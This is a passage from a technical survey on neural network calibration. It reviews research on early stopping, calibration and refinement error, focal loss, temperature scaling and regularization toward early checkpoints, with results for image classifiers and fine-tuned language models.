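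Experiments suggest that deeper networks may not need early stopping to keep their error rates low. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled images and 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. In shallow networks and models with fixed features, the error on new images of cats and dogs eventually rose as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label, and it hardly rose afterwards. The same happened when they used cross-entropy instead of squared loss, with data augmentation and a changing learning rate.

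They also derived a condition under which stopping helps in a model with a fixed kernel and squared loss. The kernel has a linear part of strength μ₁, which learns the rule shared by the examples, and a remaining part of strength μ⋆, which allows the model to fit individual labels. If a share ε of the labels is random, stopping early lowers the test error only when

μ₁ / μ⋆ > 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

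With 10% random labels, the threshold is 1.03. Below it, the model can fit a random label with a change that hardly affects other inputs, so training to the end gives the lowest error. This resembles the linear model with private features, in which fitting an isolated example changed only a weight that no other example used. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová don't know whether deep networks learn features with this property.

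They measured only error rates, so their findings don't show what happens to confidence. A network trained with cross-entropy can become more and more confident in its remaining mistakes while its error rate stays level or even falls, as happened with Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

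## Calibration of whole test sets, measured epoch by epoch

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a network whose test loss rose as its accuracy improved, like the one Soudry and colleagues observed. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 250 and 375. Test loss and test error both dropped sharply at epoch 250. The loss then rose, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was overfitting its probabilities but not its predicted classes.

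They also compared finished networks. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy on CIFAR-100, while the 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. ECE grew with depth and width, and shrank with stronger weight decay, even beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. These results describe the convolutional networks of 2017. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, note that by 2021 other researchers had found that newer designs, such as vision transformers, were better calibrated.

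### Calibration error and refinement error

Loss and error can move in opposite directions because the loss combines two quantities. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, separate them at every epoch. Take all inputs that receive the same predicted probabilities p, and let C be the true frequencies of the classes among them. With cross-entropy, the average loss on new data is then

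loss = average of Σₖ Cₖ log(Cₖ / pₖ) + average of (−Σₖ Cₖ log Cₖ)

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies. Unlike ECE, it uses logarithms and the probabilities of all classes. The second term is the refinement error, the uncertainty about the class that remains given the network's output.

Statisticians have used such splits since the 1960s. Berta and colleagues prove that the refinement error is the lowest loss that any correction of the network's outputs could reach, and that the calibration error is how much the best correction would lower the loss. Researchers can therefore estimate both by fitting a correction and measuring the loss before and after.

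The two can differ, for example, in a two-class network that gives every prediction the same confidence and is equally accurate whichever class it predicts.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 75% | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Middle | 80% | 0.85 | 0.509 | 0.009 | 0.500 |
| Late | 85% | 0.99 | 0.699 | 0.277 | 0.423 |

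The middle checkpoint has the lowest loss, but the early one is better calibrated and the late one has lower refinement error. Correcting the late checkpoint's confidence from 0.99 to 0.85 reduces its loss to 0.423, the lowest of the three.

Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that its calibration error reached its minimum before its refinement error did. Neither error was at its minimum in the epoch with the lowest validation loss. The researchers trained without weight decay to make the effect more visible, so the size of the gap in their plot isn't typical.

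### Stopping on the loss after temperature scaling

Their remedy is to ignore calibration error when choosing a checkpoint and remove it afterwards. After each epoch, they fit a temperature on the validation set and record the validation loss with that temperature applied. They keep the checkpoint with the lowest corrected loss, then apply temperature scaling to it. Fitting and evaluating the temperature on the same validation data worked as well as cross-validation, probably because the temperature is a single number.

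To measure the gains, they trained two kinds of network ten times on each of three datasets, this time with weight decay. The table gives the average test loss. Both columns include temperature scaling of the chosen checkpoint, so only the stopping rule differs.

| Network and data | Stopping on validation loss | Stopping on loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
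| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The improvements are consistent but small, at most about 4%. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's accuracy also rose, from 94.6% to 95.1%, but stopping on validation accuracy did almost as well. The rule clearly beat the alternatives only on CIFAR-100, where it lowered the loss without improving accuracy. Berta and colleagues also tried it on 196 tabular datasets, such as spreadsheets of measurements. The benefit was clear only for datasets with about 10,000 examples or more, because a small validation set makes the corrected loss too noisy.

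Ranjan and colleagues had already recommended choosing checkpoints by their performance after correction. On CIFAR-10 with about 40% wrong labels, the best temperature rose with the number of epochs, a direct sign of growing overconfidence. Their rule also averages the weights of all checkpoints so far. On satellite photographs in 62 classes of land use, choosing when to stop by the performance of the corrected, averaged network lowered that network's test error from 42.7% to 39.9%. Temperature scaling can't change the error of any one checkpoint, so this gain came from averaging over a longer stretch of training.

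Calibration error and refinement error can reach their minima at different points in training, even in a linear classifier. Berta and colleagues analysed one on two overlapping Gaussian clouds, describing its weights with two numbers, a and s. The first measures how well the weights' direction matches the best classifier's, and the second measures the size of the scores. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the refinement error also depends only on a. The calibration error is zero when s = a, but training does not force them to be equal.

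Berta and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on large weights, which plays a role similar to training time, to find out which minimum comes first. When most features were about equally informative, the calibration error reached its minimum first, as it did for images. When a few informative features were hidden among many poor ones, the refinement error reached its minimum first. Choosing the penalty by refinement error instead of loss reduced the final loss by up to 25%. Wu and colleagues proved that well-timed stopping brings the calibration error to zero as the amount of training data grows without limit. The two results are compatible because Berta and colleagues studied a different limit, in which the number of input dimensions grows in proportion to the data.

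### Calibration error and the curvature of the loss

Morosini and colleagues measured how calibration on the training set develops, which neither Guo nor Berta and colleagues examined. Alongside it they measured the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Their measure of curvature was the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the matrix of second derivatives. Calculating this eigenvalue many times takes a lot of computation, so they trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10.

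Training ECE was small at the start, when the network was neither confident nor accurate. It rose as the curvature approached the highest level at which the learning rate still allows stable steps. ECE and curvature peaked at about the same time and then fell together. Morosini and colleagues repeated this with five optimizers at four learning rates each. The optimizers included AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, and Muon, which makes the update about equally large in all directions. The table shows the average correlation between ECE and curvature over training.

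| Optimizer | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

On test data, the relation holds for three optimizers and disappears for the other two. Muon's correlation had a standard deviation of 0.28 across learning rates, so it is better read as zero than as negative. High correlations are weak evidence of a causal link, because any two curves that rise once and fall once at about the same time will correlate strongly.

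The comparison between optimizers is more informative about cause, and it shows that low curvature alone doesn't produce good calibration on the training set. Sharpness-aware minimization kept curvature lower than ordinary training did, but its training ECE peaked at a similar height and fell more slowly. Muon's training ECE had a much lower peak and fell faster. The same was true of BulkSGD, which removes the part of each gradient that lies along the most curved directions, even though its curvature climbed into the thousands. Morosini and colleagues conclude that calibration during training depends on how far the updates move along steeply curved directions. Muon's benefit did not carry over to new images, since its test ECE stayed high while its training ECE dropped to nearly zero.

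### A bound that depends on the hardest examples

They explain the link between calibration and curvature through the margins. For any single prediction, compare the confidence with 1 if the prediction is right and with 0 if it is wrong. The difference is never larger than the probability missing from the correct class, 1 − p_c. If there are K classes and the example's margin is m, this missing probability is at most (K − 1) exp(−m). Averaging over examples gives

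ECE ≤ (K − 1) × average of exp(−m)

The curvature has an upper bound of the same form, multiplied by a factor that depends on how strongly the weights affect the scores. Once every training margin is positive, training ECE is also at least 1/K times the average of exp(−m). As the margins grow, both the curvature and training ECE must go to zero, provided the weights' effect on the scores stays bounded.

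Because the margin is in the exponent, a few examples can account for most of the average. Suppose a network correctly classifies 100 training images from two classes, 95 with a margin of 6 and five with a margin of 0.5. The average of exp(−m) is 0.033, and the five hard images contribute 93% of it. The actual ECE is 0.021, and the same five contribute 89% of that. The hardest examples therefore account for most of the calibration error that remains on a fitted training set.

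The bound is much less useful on test data. A single confident error with a margin of −6 among 100 images adds 4.0 to the average, while ECE cannot exceed one. The bound also doesn't explain why training ECE rises. Before training, the margins are close to zero, so with ten classes the bound is about 9, although ECE is small. Morosini and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight, and they found the strong correlation in the middle of training surprising.

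They obtained more direct evidence about margins by training a larger network, a ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10. With ordinary cross-entropy and SGD, it reached 100% accuracy and an ECE of 0.000 on the training set, but 75.2% and 0.081 on the test set. They then added terms to the loss that keep margins large when the image changes slightly. Test ECE fell with all four optimizers they tried, and the largest drop was with Muon, from 0.065 to 0.019. Accuracy also rose, so larger margins may not be the only reason ECE fell.

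### The gap between training and test calibration

Carrell and colleagues made the difference between the two datasets the centre of their explanation. They start from an inequality that always holds:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

They then make two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy. Training ECE is close to zero throughout training, even while the network still makes many mistakes on its training set. And the gap in ECE is no larger than the gap in error:

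|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|

If both claims hold, a network that is badly calibrated on new data must also make considerably more mistakes there than on its training set.

They tested this by training a vision transformer to tell cars from trucks on 10,000 images for 100 epochs. During roughly the first 1,000 batches, ECE stayed below 0.05 on both training and test data, although the test error was above 20%. After that, the network became overconfident on new images. By about batch 4,000, its training ECE was near zero and its test ECE was close to its test error. Training indefinitely would make the two test figures equal, because the network would give every prediction a confidence of one. The second claim also held for convolutional networks, several other designs, and a ten-class version of the task.

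The inequality also fits Morosini and colleagues' ResNet-20, but loosely. With SGD, the gap between training and test error was 24.8 percentage points, while the gap in ECE was only 8.1. The inequality also helps explain Guo and colleagues' result, where calibration got worse although test error fell. Test error fell by two points, so if training error fell by more than that, the gap between them still widened.

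Carrell and colleagues' first claim is harder to reconcile with Morosini and colleagues' finding that training ECE rises to a peak before it falls. The two results may differ partly in degree, because Carrell and colleagues don't define "close to zero" exactly and count values just under 0.05 as small. The tasks also differ. Carrell and colleagues say the claim doesn't hold universally, and a small, fully connected network on ten classes may be an exception.

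### One pass over the data or several

In the same study, Carrell and colleagues changed only whether the network saw its images repeatedly. They used five million artificial images produced by a model trained on CIFAR-10. One network trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs. The other trained for the same number of steps on a million images, seeing each one once. The two networks had similar test ECE for about 500 batches. Then it rose in the first network and went to zero in the second.

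The gradient explains why repetition matters. Suppose a two-class network gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9, which corresponds to a difference of 2.2 between the two class scores. If all scores grow by a small percentage, the loss changes in proportion to

2.2 × (confidence − accuracy)

On new images, where the network is right 80% of the time, the slope of the loss with respect to the scale of the scores is +0.22. Larger scores would raise the loss, so gradient descent shrinks them. On images the network has already fitted, accuracy is 100% and the slope is −0.22, so gradient descent enlarges the scores. In a single pass, every batch consists of new examples, so overconfidence raises the training loss immediately. When examples are repeated, the training loss no longer penalizes overconfidence on new data.

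This helps explain why large language models are often well calibrated after pretraining, during which they typically see most of their text only once. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe such models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but say that later training to follow instructions and satisfy human raters makes calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. Berta and colleagues also report that pretrained models tend to lose their calibration during fine-tuning, which usually repeats a small dataset. Few developers publish the numbers needed to measure this effect in current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no measure of calibration in any of them.

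However, fine-tuning changes the kind of text and often the objective, as well as the number of passes. Two other proposed explanations don't require any repetition. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) suggests, based on earlier work, that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

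*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) separates repetition from these other changes by varying the number of epochs. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, to propose chemical formulas for materials. They sampled 16 answers and measured the model's confidence in a formula as the share of answers that gave it. They also varied the monofact rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. After one epoch, ECE was about the same at every monofact rate. After three or five epochs, it increased with the monofact rate. Repetition therefore harmed calibration most when many facts appeared only once in the training data, and one would expect a model to learn such facts late.

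The pattern Guo and colleagues saw also appears in current fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), validation loss for models with eight billion parameters was lowest after about two epochs, but a separate judge of answer quality rated the checkpoint from epoch eight at least as highly as the one from epoch two.

Ranking changes less regularly. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured it on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and higher is better. With average token probability as the confidence, one epoch of fine-tuning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.36 on questions about short texts, and the remaining epochs left it at 0.35. On translation from English to Afrikaans, it rose from 0.09 to 0.35 and then to 0.37. On school mathematics, it stayed near zero. For some other measures of confidence, the score dropped by up to 0.29 from one epoch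 to the next. Whether further epochs damage the ranking therefore depends on the task and the measure of confidence.

### Differences that averages hide

These studies of calibration all average over many examples, and an average can stay the same while parts of it change a great deal. In *Continual Calibration* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model on one task after another and had it produce sets of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. After fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews, the share of sets containing the right answer, averaged over six tasks, fell from 90% to 67%. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 87% to 34%, while accuracy changed by only two points. In a larger model, fitting a separate temperature for each task still left an average shortfall of 11.4 points.

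A network can also be underconfident on easy examples and overconfident on hard ones within a single test set. Suppose 900 easy images have an accuracy of 98% and 100 hard ones an accuracy of 50%, and the network gives all of them a confidence of 0.932. Overall accuracy is also 93.2%, so ECE is zero, even though the network is underconfident by about 0.05 on the easy images and overconfident by about 0.43 on the hard ones. Temperature scaling would change nothing, because average confidence already matches overall accuracy.

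ECE also doesn't capture most of the ranking problem that Geifman and colleagues found among easy images. Late in training, most predictions fall into the highest-confidence group, as they did in Carrell and colleagues' network. An error in that group can move above hundreds of correct predictions in the confidence ranking without changing the group's average confidence or accuracy.

Refinement error does reflect such changes, but the effect can be too small to notice. Geifman and colleagues' network was wrong on about 6% of the more confident half of its test images. Suppose an early checkpoint could divide these images into two equal groups, with error rates of 1% and 11%, and the finished network could not tell the groups apart. The refinement error would rise by 0.026 on this half and by 0.013 on the whole test set. Berta and colleagues' ResNet-18 had a corrected loss of 0.983 on CIFAR-100,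 so a rise of 0.013 would change it by about 1%, and progress on harder images could easily outweigh that.

Stopping at the lowest refinement error may therefore select a checkpoint that ranks easy images less well than an earlier one did. Berta and colleagues report calibration and refinement error only for whole datasets, so their results can't confirm or rule this out. One could check by grouping test images by when they were learned in separate runs, then estimating both errors for each group at every epoch.

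## Training methods that try to prevent late overconfidence

If fitting hard examples late in training makes a network overconfident, giving those examples less weight should reduce the overconfidence and giving them more weight should increase it. Several training methods test this by changing the late updates, although their inventors mainly wanted to improve calibration.

### Misclassified test images

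*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) first looks at which test images make the loss rise late in training. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs with cross-entropy and divided the learning rate by 10 after epochs 150 and 250. After epoch 150, the average test loss and the expected calibration error (ECE) both rose. The loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the whole rise in loss came from the misclassified ones. The network became more certain of its predictions in both groups.

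The average loss over all test images went up, so the network must have become more confident in many of its remaining mistakes. Correcting the mildest errors and leaving the worst can raise the average loss per error, but it lowers the total loss, so it can't explain the rise across all images. The result doesn't show which training examples were responsible, since both easy and hard ones push the network toward larger scores once it classifies them correctly.

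### Focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues then replaced cross-entropy with focal loss, which other researchers had designed for object detection. If p is the probability of the labelled class,

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

With γ = 0 this is cross-entropy. A larger exponent γ shrinks the loss on examples the network already fits well. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

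With γ = 3, this factor has the following effect on the error for the labelled class:

| Probability of the labelled class | Error with cross-entropy | Factor g | Error with focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.29 | 1.16 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000004 | 0.00000004 |

Focal loss therefore gives hard examples much more weight than cross-entropy does. In the earlier case of 95 easy examples at a probability of 0.90 and five hard ones at 0.10, the hard ones supplied 32% of the total error, but with focal loss they supply more than 99%.

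With focal loss, the ResNet-50's expected calibration error fell from 4.35% to 1.48%, which suggests that this concentration on hard examples is not what harms calibration.

### Why calibration improves anyway

The factor does more than shift weight towards hard examples. It also nearly removes the push on every example that the network has fitted, including hard ones it has only just learned. With cross-entropy, the margin m of a single fitted example grows as log t. With focal loss and two classes, g is about (1 + γ)(1 − p)^γ near p = 1, so the margin grows only as

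m ≈ log((1 + γ)² t) / (1 + γ)

At t = 10,000 the margin is about 9.2 with cross-entropy and 3.0 with focal loss at γ = 3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.95. Mukhoti and colleagues saw a matching change in the last-layer weights of their ResNet-50s. The norm of these weights was at first larger with focal loss, but between epochs 150 and 250 it became larger with cross-entropy.

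Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, give a more general explanation. Suppose the same input occurs 100 times in the training set, 80 times with a positive label and 20 with a negative one. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network predicts 0.8, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at just over 0.62. They prove that using focal loss is equivalent to raising the network's confidence with a fixed function, then applying a loss that is lowest at the true probability. With two classes, this function is very close to temperature scaling. For γ = 3, it multiplies the scores by between 3.3 and 4.

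Training with focal loss is therefore much like multiplying the scores by almost four before computing the loss, then using the network without the multiplication. The predictions are underconfident on the training set, but the network makes more mistakes on new data, so the same confidence is about right there. When every image has just one recorded label, focal loss is still lowest at complete certainty, as Mukhoti and colleagues note, but the network approaches certainty much more slowly.

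Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the Brier loss, which helps separate the two effects of focal loss. The Brier loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label. With two classes, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times 4p(1 − p), which is about 0.04 at a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. The Brier loss therefore weakens the push on fitted examples, as focal loss does, but also on the most badly misclassified ones. Across the study's eleven combinations of network and dataset, the average ECE was 11.8% with cross-entropy, 5.3% with the Brier loss and 4.8% with focal loss at γ = 3. The Brier and focal losses improved calibration about equally even though they treat the hardest examples in opposite ways, which suggests that the weaker push on fitted examples matters most.

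Some methods reverse focal loss's emphasis on hard examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) describes an inverse focal loss that emphasizes correct but underconfident predictions. *AdaFocal* (2022) adjusts focal loss's γ parameter for groups of examples according to whether the network is over- or underconfident on similar validation examples, and switches to the inverse loss when focal loss leaves too much underconfidence. The best loss for calibration therefore depends on whether the network is overconfident or underconfident.

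These results contradict the simplest version of the claim, that hard examples do harm just by making up a large share of the gradient. A narrower version is still possible, in which the damage comes from the last stretch of fitting, when the network raises its probability for the correct class from 0.6 to 0.99 on a hard example it already gets right. Focal loss also shrinks the gradient during that stretch, so it can't separate the effect of hard examples from that of growing scores in general.

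### Focal loss after temperature scaling

If focal loss works mainly by keeping scores small, temperature scaling should give an ordinary network most of the same gain. The table compares the two using ECE (in percent) from Mukhoti and colleagues' results, with γ = 3 for focal loss.

| Network and data | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Focal loss | Focal loss, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
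| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.35 | 1.35 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52 | 3.42 | 5.13 | 1.97 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 15.32 | 5.48 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Convolutional network, news articles | 17.92 | 2.39 | 8.67 | 3.51 |
| Recurrent network, film reviews | 7.37 | 2.62 | 16.05 | 1.78 |
| Average of all eleven combinations | 11.8 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.9 |

Temperature scaling reduced the average advantage of focal loss over cross-entropy from 7.0 percentage points to 0.8. Scaled cross-entropy had a lower average ECE than unscaled focal loss. On the film reviews, focal loss alone more than doubled ECE. The best temperature there was 0.5, which means the scores were too small.

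Even after temperature scaling, networks trained with focal loss had a lower test loss than those trained with cross-entropy in all nine combinations of network and image dataset, for example 0.87 instead of 1.07 for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. On both text datasets, their loss was higher. The loss after temperature scaling estimates refinement error, so focal loss seems to have improved more than the size of the scores on images. The estimate is rough because the researchers chose the temperature that minimized ECE, not loss.

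They also counted the test images with a confidence above 0.99 after temperature scaling. For a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, 11.5% of the images passed this threshold, and 2.6% of those predictions were wrong (about 30 errors among 1,150 images). With focal loss, 31.1% passed and 0.3% were wrong (about 10 errors among 3,110). So the focal-loss network ranked its most confident predictions better, even though hard examples had dominated its late updates more. If such updates damaged the ranking of easy images, one would expect the opposite result. The evidence is thin, though, because the ResNet-50s differed by only one or two errors.

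Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods don't help to tell a model's errors from its correct predictions, or even make it harder. Zhu and colleagues later reported the same problem for most methods of estimating confidence.

Focal loss did not reduce accuracy much in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments. With γ = 3, the error rate rose by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points for all four networks on CIFAR-10 and fell for three of the four on CIFAR-100. The largest increase in error was 2.6 points, on the news articles.

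Stopping training when calibration is best can substantially increase test error. The ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 was best calibrated at epoch 151, with an ECE of 1.69% and a test error of 7.34%. By the end of training its error had fallen to 4.95%, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 1.35%, so it was both more accurate and slightly better calibrated than at epoch 151. Berta and colleagues propose stopping based on the loss after temperature scaling, which avoids this problem.

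### Confidence that follows the training record

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, used the order of learning to train a network's confidence. They reasoned from Toneva and colleagues' work on forgetting events and Geifman and colleagues' work on easy images that the share of epochs in which a network classifies an example correctly roughly indicates how likely it is to be right about such examples. Their correctness ranking loss trains the network to be more confident on examples with a higher share.

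Let c be the share of an image's appearances so far in which the network classified it correctly, and κ the network's current confidence. For two images i and j with cᵢ > cⱼ, the added loss is

max(0, (cᵢ − cⱼ) − (κᵢ − κⱼ))

The added loss for a pair of images is zero only if the network is more confident about the image it has classified correctly more often, by at least the difference between the two images' shares of correct epochs. Suppose that after 100 epochs, the network has got one image right 90 times and another 30 times, and its confidence is 0.99 for both. The added loss is 0.60, and it pushes the first confidence up and the second down. If the network gets both images right in all of the next 200 epochs, their shares rise to 0.97 and 0.77, and the required gap shrinks to 0.20. The network's confidence in a late-learned image can therefore rise, but only gradually. Cross-entropy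 remains in the total loss, so the network still learns the labels.

In practice, the method compares each image in a batch only with the next one, which adds almost no computation. Moon and colleagues trained three architectures on three datasets, five times each. The table shows results for the ResNet-110 on all three datasets and for the other two architectures on CIFAR-100 only. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training first, and E-AURC values are multiplied by 1,000.

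| Network and data | Accuracy (%) | E-AURC | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.1 → 94.0 | 7.34 → 4.21 | 4.46 → 1.23 |
| ResNet-110, SVHN | 96.5 → 96.8 | 7.38 → 3.74 | 2.79 → 0.85 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 72.9 → 74.2 | 46.50 → 36.90 | 16.58 → 11.52 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 73.5 → 74.1 | 38.61 → 34.84 | 19.81 → 13.86 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 75.4 → 76.8 | 38.63 → 32.57 | 12.67 → 8.59 |

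E-AURC fell in all nine combinations. Accuracy rose in seven and fell by less than 0.2 percentage points in the other two. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-110's ranking improved by 43% without a rise in accuracy, so accuracy can't explain that gain. Temperature scaling couldn't have produced it either, because it hardly changes the ranking. That argument doesn't extend to the improvement in ECE, which was measured without temperature scaling, and the networks trained on CIFAR-100 remained badly overconfident.

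With ordinary training, the ResNet-110's ranking on CIFAR-100 got worse while the test loss was rising. With the added term, the ranking kept improving even while the test loss rose slightly. So a network can fit its late examples without losing ranking quality if something limits how confident it becomes about them.

In all nine combinations, a single network trained this way also had a lower E-AURC than the average of ten checkpoints from an ordinary run. The benefit was smaller for ensembles. For an ensemble of five ResNet-110s on CIFAR-100, the added loss (at half its usual weight) reduced E-AURC by 5%, compared with 21% for a single network. Some of the benefit of using the training record is therefore probably the same noise reduction that an ensemble gives.

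Moon and colleagues' results are the most direct evidence that learning order carries useful information about confidence. But any loss term that keeps some confidences below one might help somewhat. One could test how much the records themselves contribute by shuffling them among the images and retraining. The method will probably leave the network underconfident on rare but clear images, even after it has learned them, because it learns them late.

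### An early copy of the network as a reference

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, use an earlier stage of training in another way. They tracked ECE and the error rate on validation data for a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and the language model Llama3-8B. In all three, ECE was lowest early in training or fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little. When they trained Llama3-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, its accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early and a late step, but its ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%.

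The ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was best calibrated partway through training, with its lowest ECE at epoch 60 of 200. At epoch 40, the network had not yet separated the classes well, and its accuracy and calibration were both worse. At epoch 60, the classes formed clearer clusters in the network's internal features, with low-confidence images near the boundaries. By epoch 200, the clusters were compact and hardly any low-confidence images remained.

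Epoch 60 is also when the learning rate first drops, to a fifth of its initial value. Mukhoti and colleagues' network was also best calibrated just after its first drop. The point at which calibration is best may therefore depend as much on the learning rate schedule as on how many hard examples the network has fitted. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer and the language models were also best calibrated early, and their learning rates fell smoothly.

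Xie and colleagues then divided CIFAR-10 images into certain and uncertain groups by the network's confidence at epoch 60. With ordinary training, confidence in the certain images stayed high, and confidence in the uncertain ones rose to almost the same level. Some of this rise is a selection effect like the one in Geifman and colleagues' experiment, but selection alone would not make confidence in the two groups nearly equal.

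Their remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the early network and penalize the later one for moving away from it. The loss is

cross-entropy + α × KL(p_early, p) + β × KL(q, p)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first penalty compares the current probabilities p with those of the early network. The second compares them with probabilities q that depend on how close the image lies to the centre of each class in the early network's features. The researchers recommend values between 0.1 and 0.3 for both weights.

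With the first penalty alone, the loss on a training example is lowest at

p = (y + α × p_early) / (1 + α)

where y is the label written as zeros and ones. Let α be 0.2. If the early network gave the label a probability of 0.99, the best value is 0.998. If it gave 0.60, the best value is 0.93, and if it gave only 0.10, it is 0.85. So the network still learns to predict the label in every case, but its scores no longer grow without limit, and they stop growing sooner for images it was unsure about. Liu and colleagues' method for wrong labels, by contrast, can stop the network from fitting a label at all.

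The results against ordinary training, averaged over three runs, were:

| Model and data | ECE, ordinary (%) | ECE, new method (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 3.36 | 0.54 | 94.57 | 94.63 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 9.19 | 1.28 | 76.75 | 77.66 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 5.54 | 1.38 | 64.45 | 65.31 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 9.56 | 0.89 | 87.61 | 87.54 |
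| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 17.24 | 3.60 | 81.31 | 80.94 |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Easy | 6.54 | 1.67 | 92.81 | 92.72 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 6.42 | 2.19 | 93.40 | 93.90 |

The method lowers accuracy slightly on data like the training set, but it can lower it more on other data. Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested on ARC-Challenge, another such set. Its accuracy was 77.6% with the method and 79.8% without it, while its expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.3% with the method and 18.3% without it.

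To test whether the reference copy has to be early, Xie and colleagues repeated the training with a late copy that was more accurate but worse calibrated. With the late copy, the ResNet-50's ECE was 2.14%, 6.24% and 3.63% on the three image datasets, which is lower than with ordinary training but much higher than with the early copy. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the early network's probabilities and features, and the rest from having any softer target.

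In language models, though, the best "early" reference can be the model before any fine-tuning, as it was for Llama3-8B on the two ARC datasets. In that case the method preserves calibration from pretraining, and the order in which the model learns the fine-tuning examples may have little to do with the result.

The study also compared other methods under the same conditions. Focal loss with γ = 2 reduced the ResNet-50's ECE to between 1.6% and 1.8% on the three image datasets, but accuracy fell by 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points. Moon and colleagues' ranking loss worked well on CIFAR-10, with an ECE of 0.86%, but slightly raised Llama3-8B's ECE on both ARC datasets. The increase is probably because the model answers most of these questions correctly from the start and trains only briefly, so its record of right and wrong answers differs little between questions.

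Xie and colleagues did not compare the new method with temperature scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues' temperature-scaled ResNet-50s had ECEs of 1.35%, 3.42% and 5.48% on the same three datasets, higher than the new method's 0.54%, 1.28% and 1.38%. But the two studies trained their networks differently, so this is only weak evidence that the new method would do better in a direct comparison. One reason to expect some advantage is that a single temperature lowers confidence in all predictions by the same rule, whereas the early copy sets a different target for each training image. If that effect carries over to new images, the ranking of predictions by confidence should improve too, which E-AURC would measure. Xie and colleagues found that the method slightly improved how well confidence separates test images from images of a different dataset, but they did not measure how well it separates correct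 predictions from errors.

### Learning to refine predictions by reinforcement

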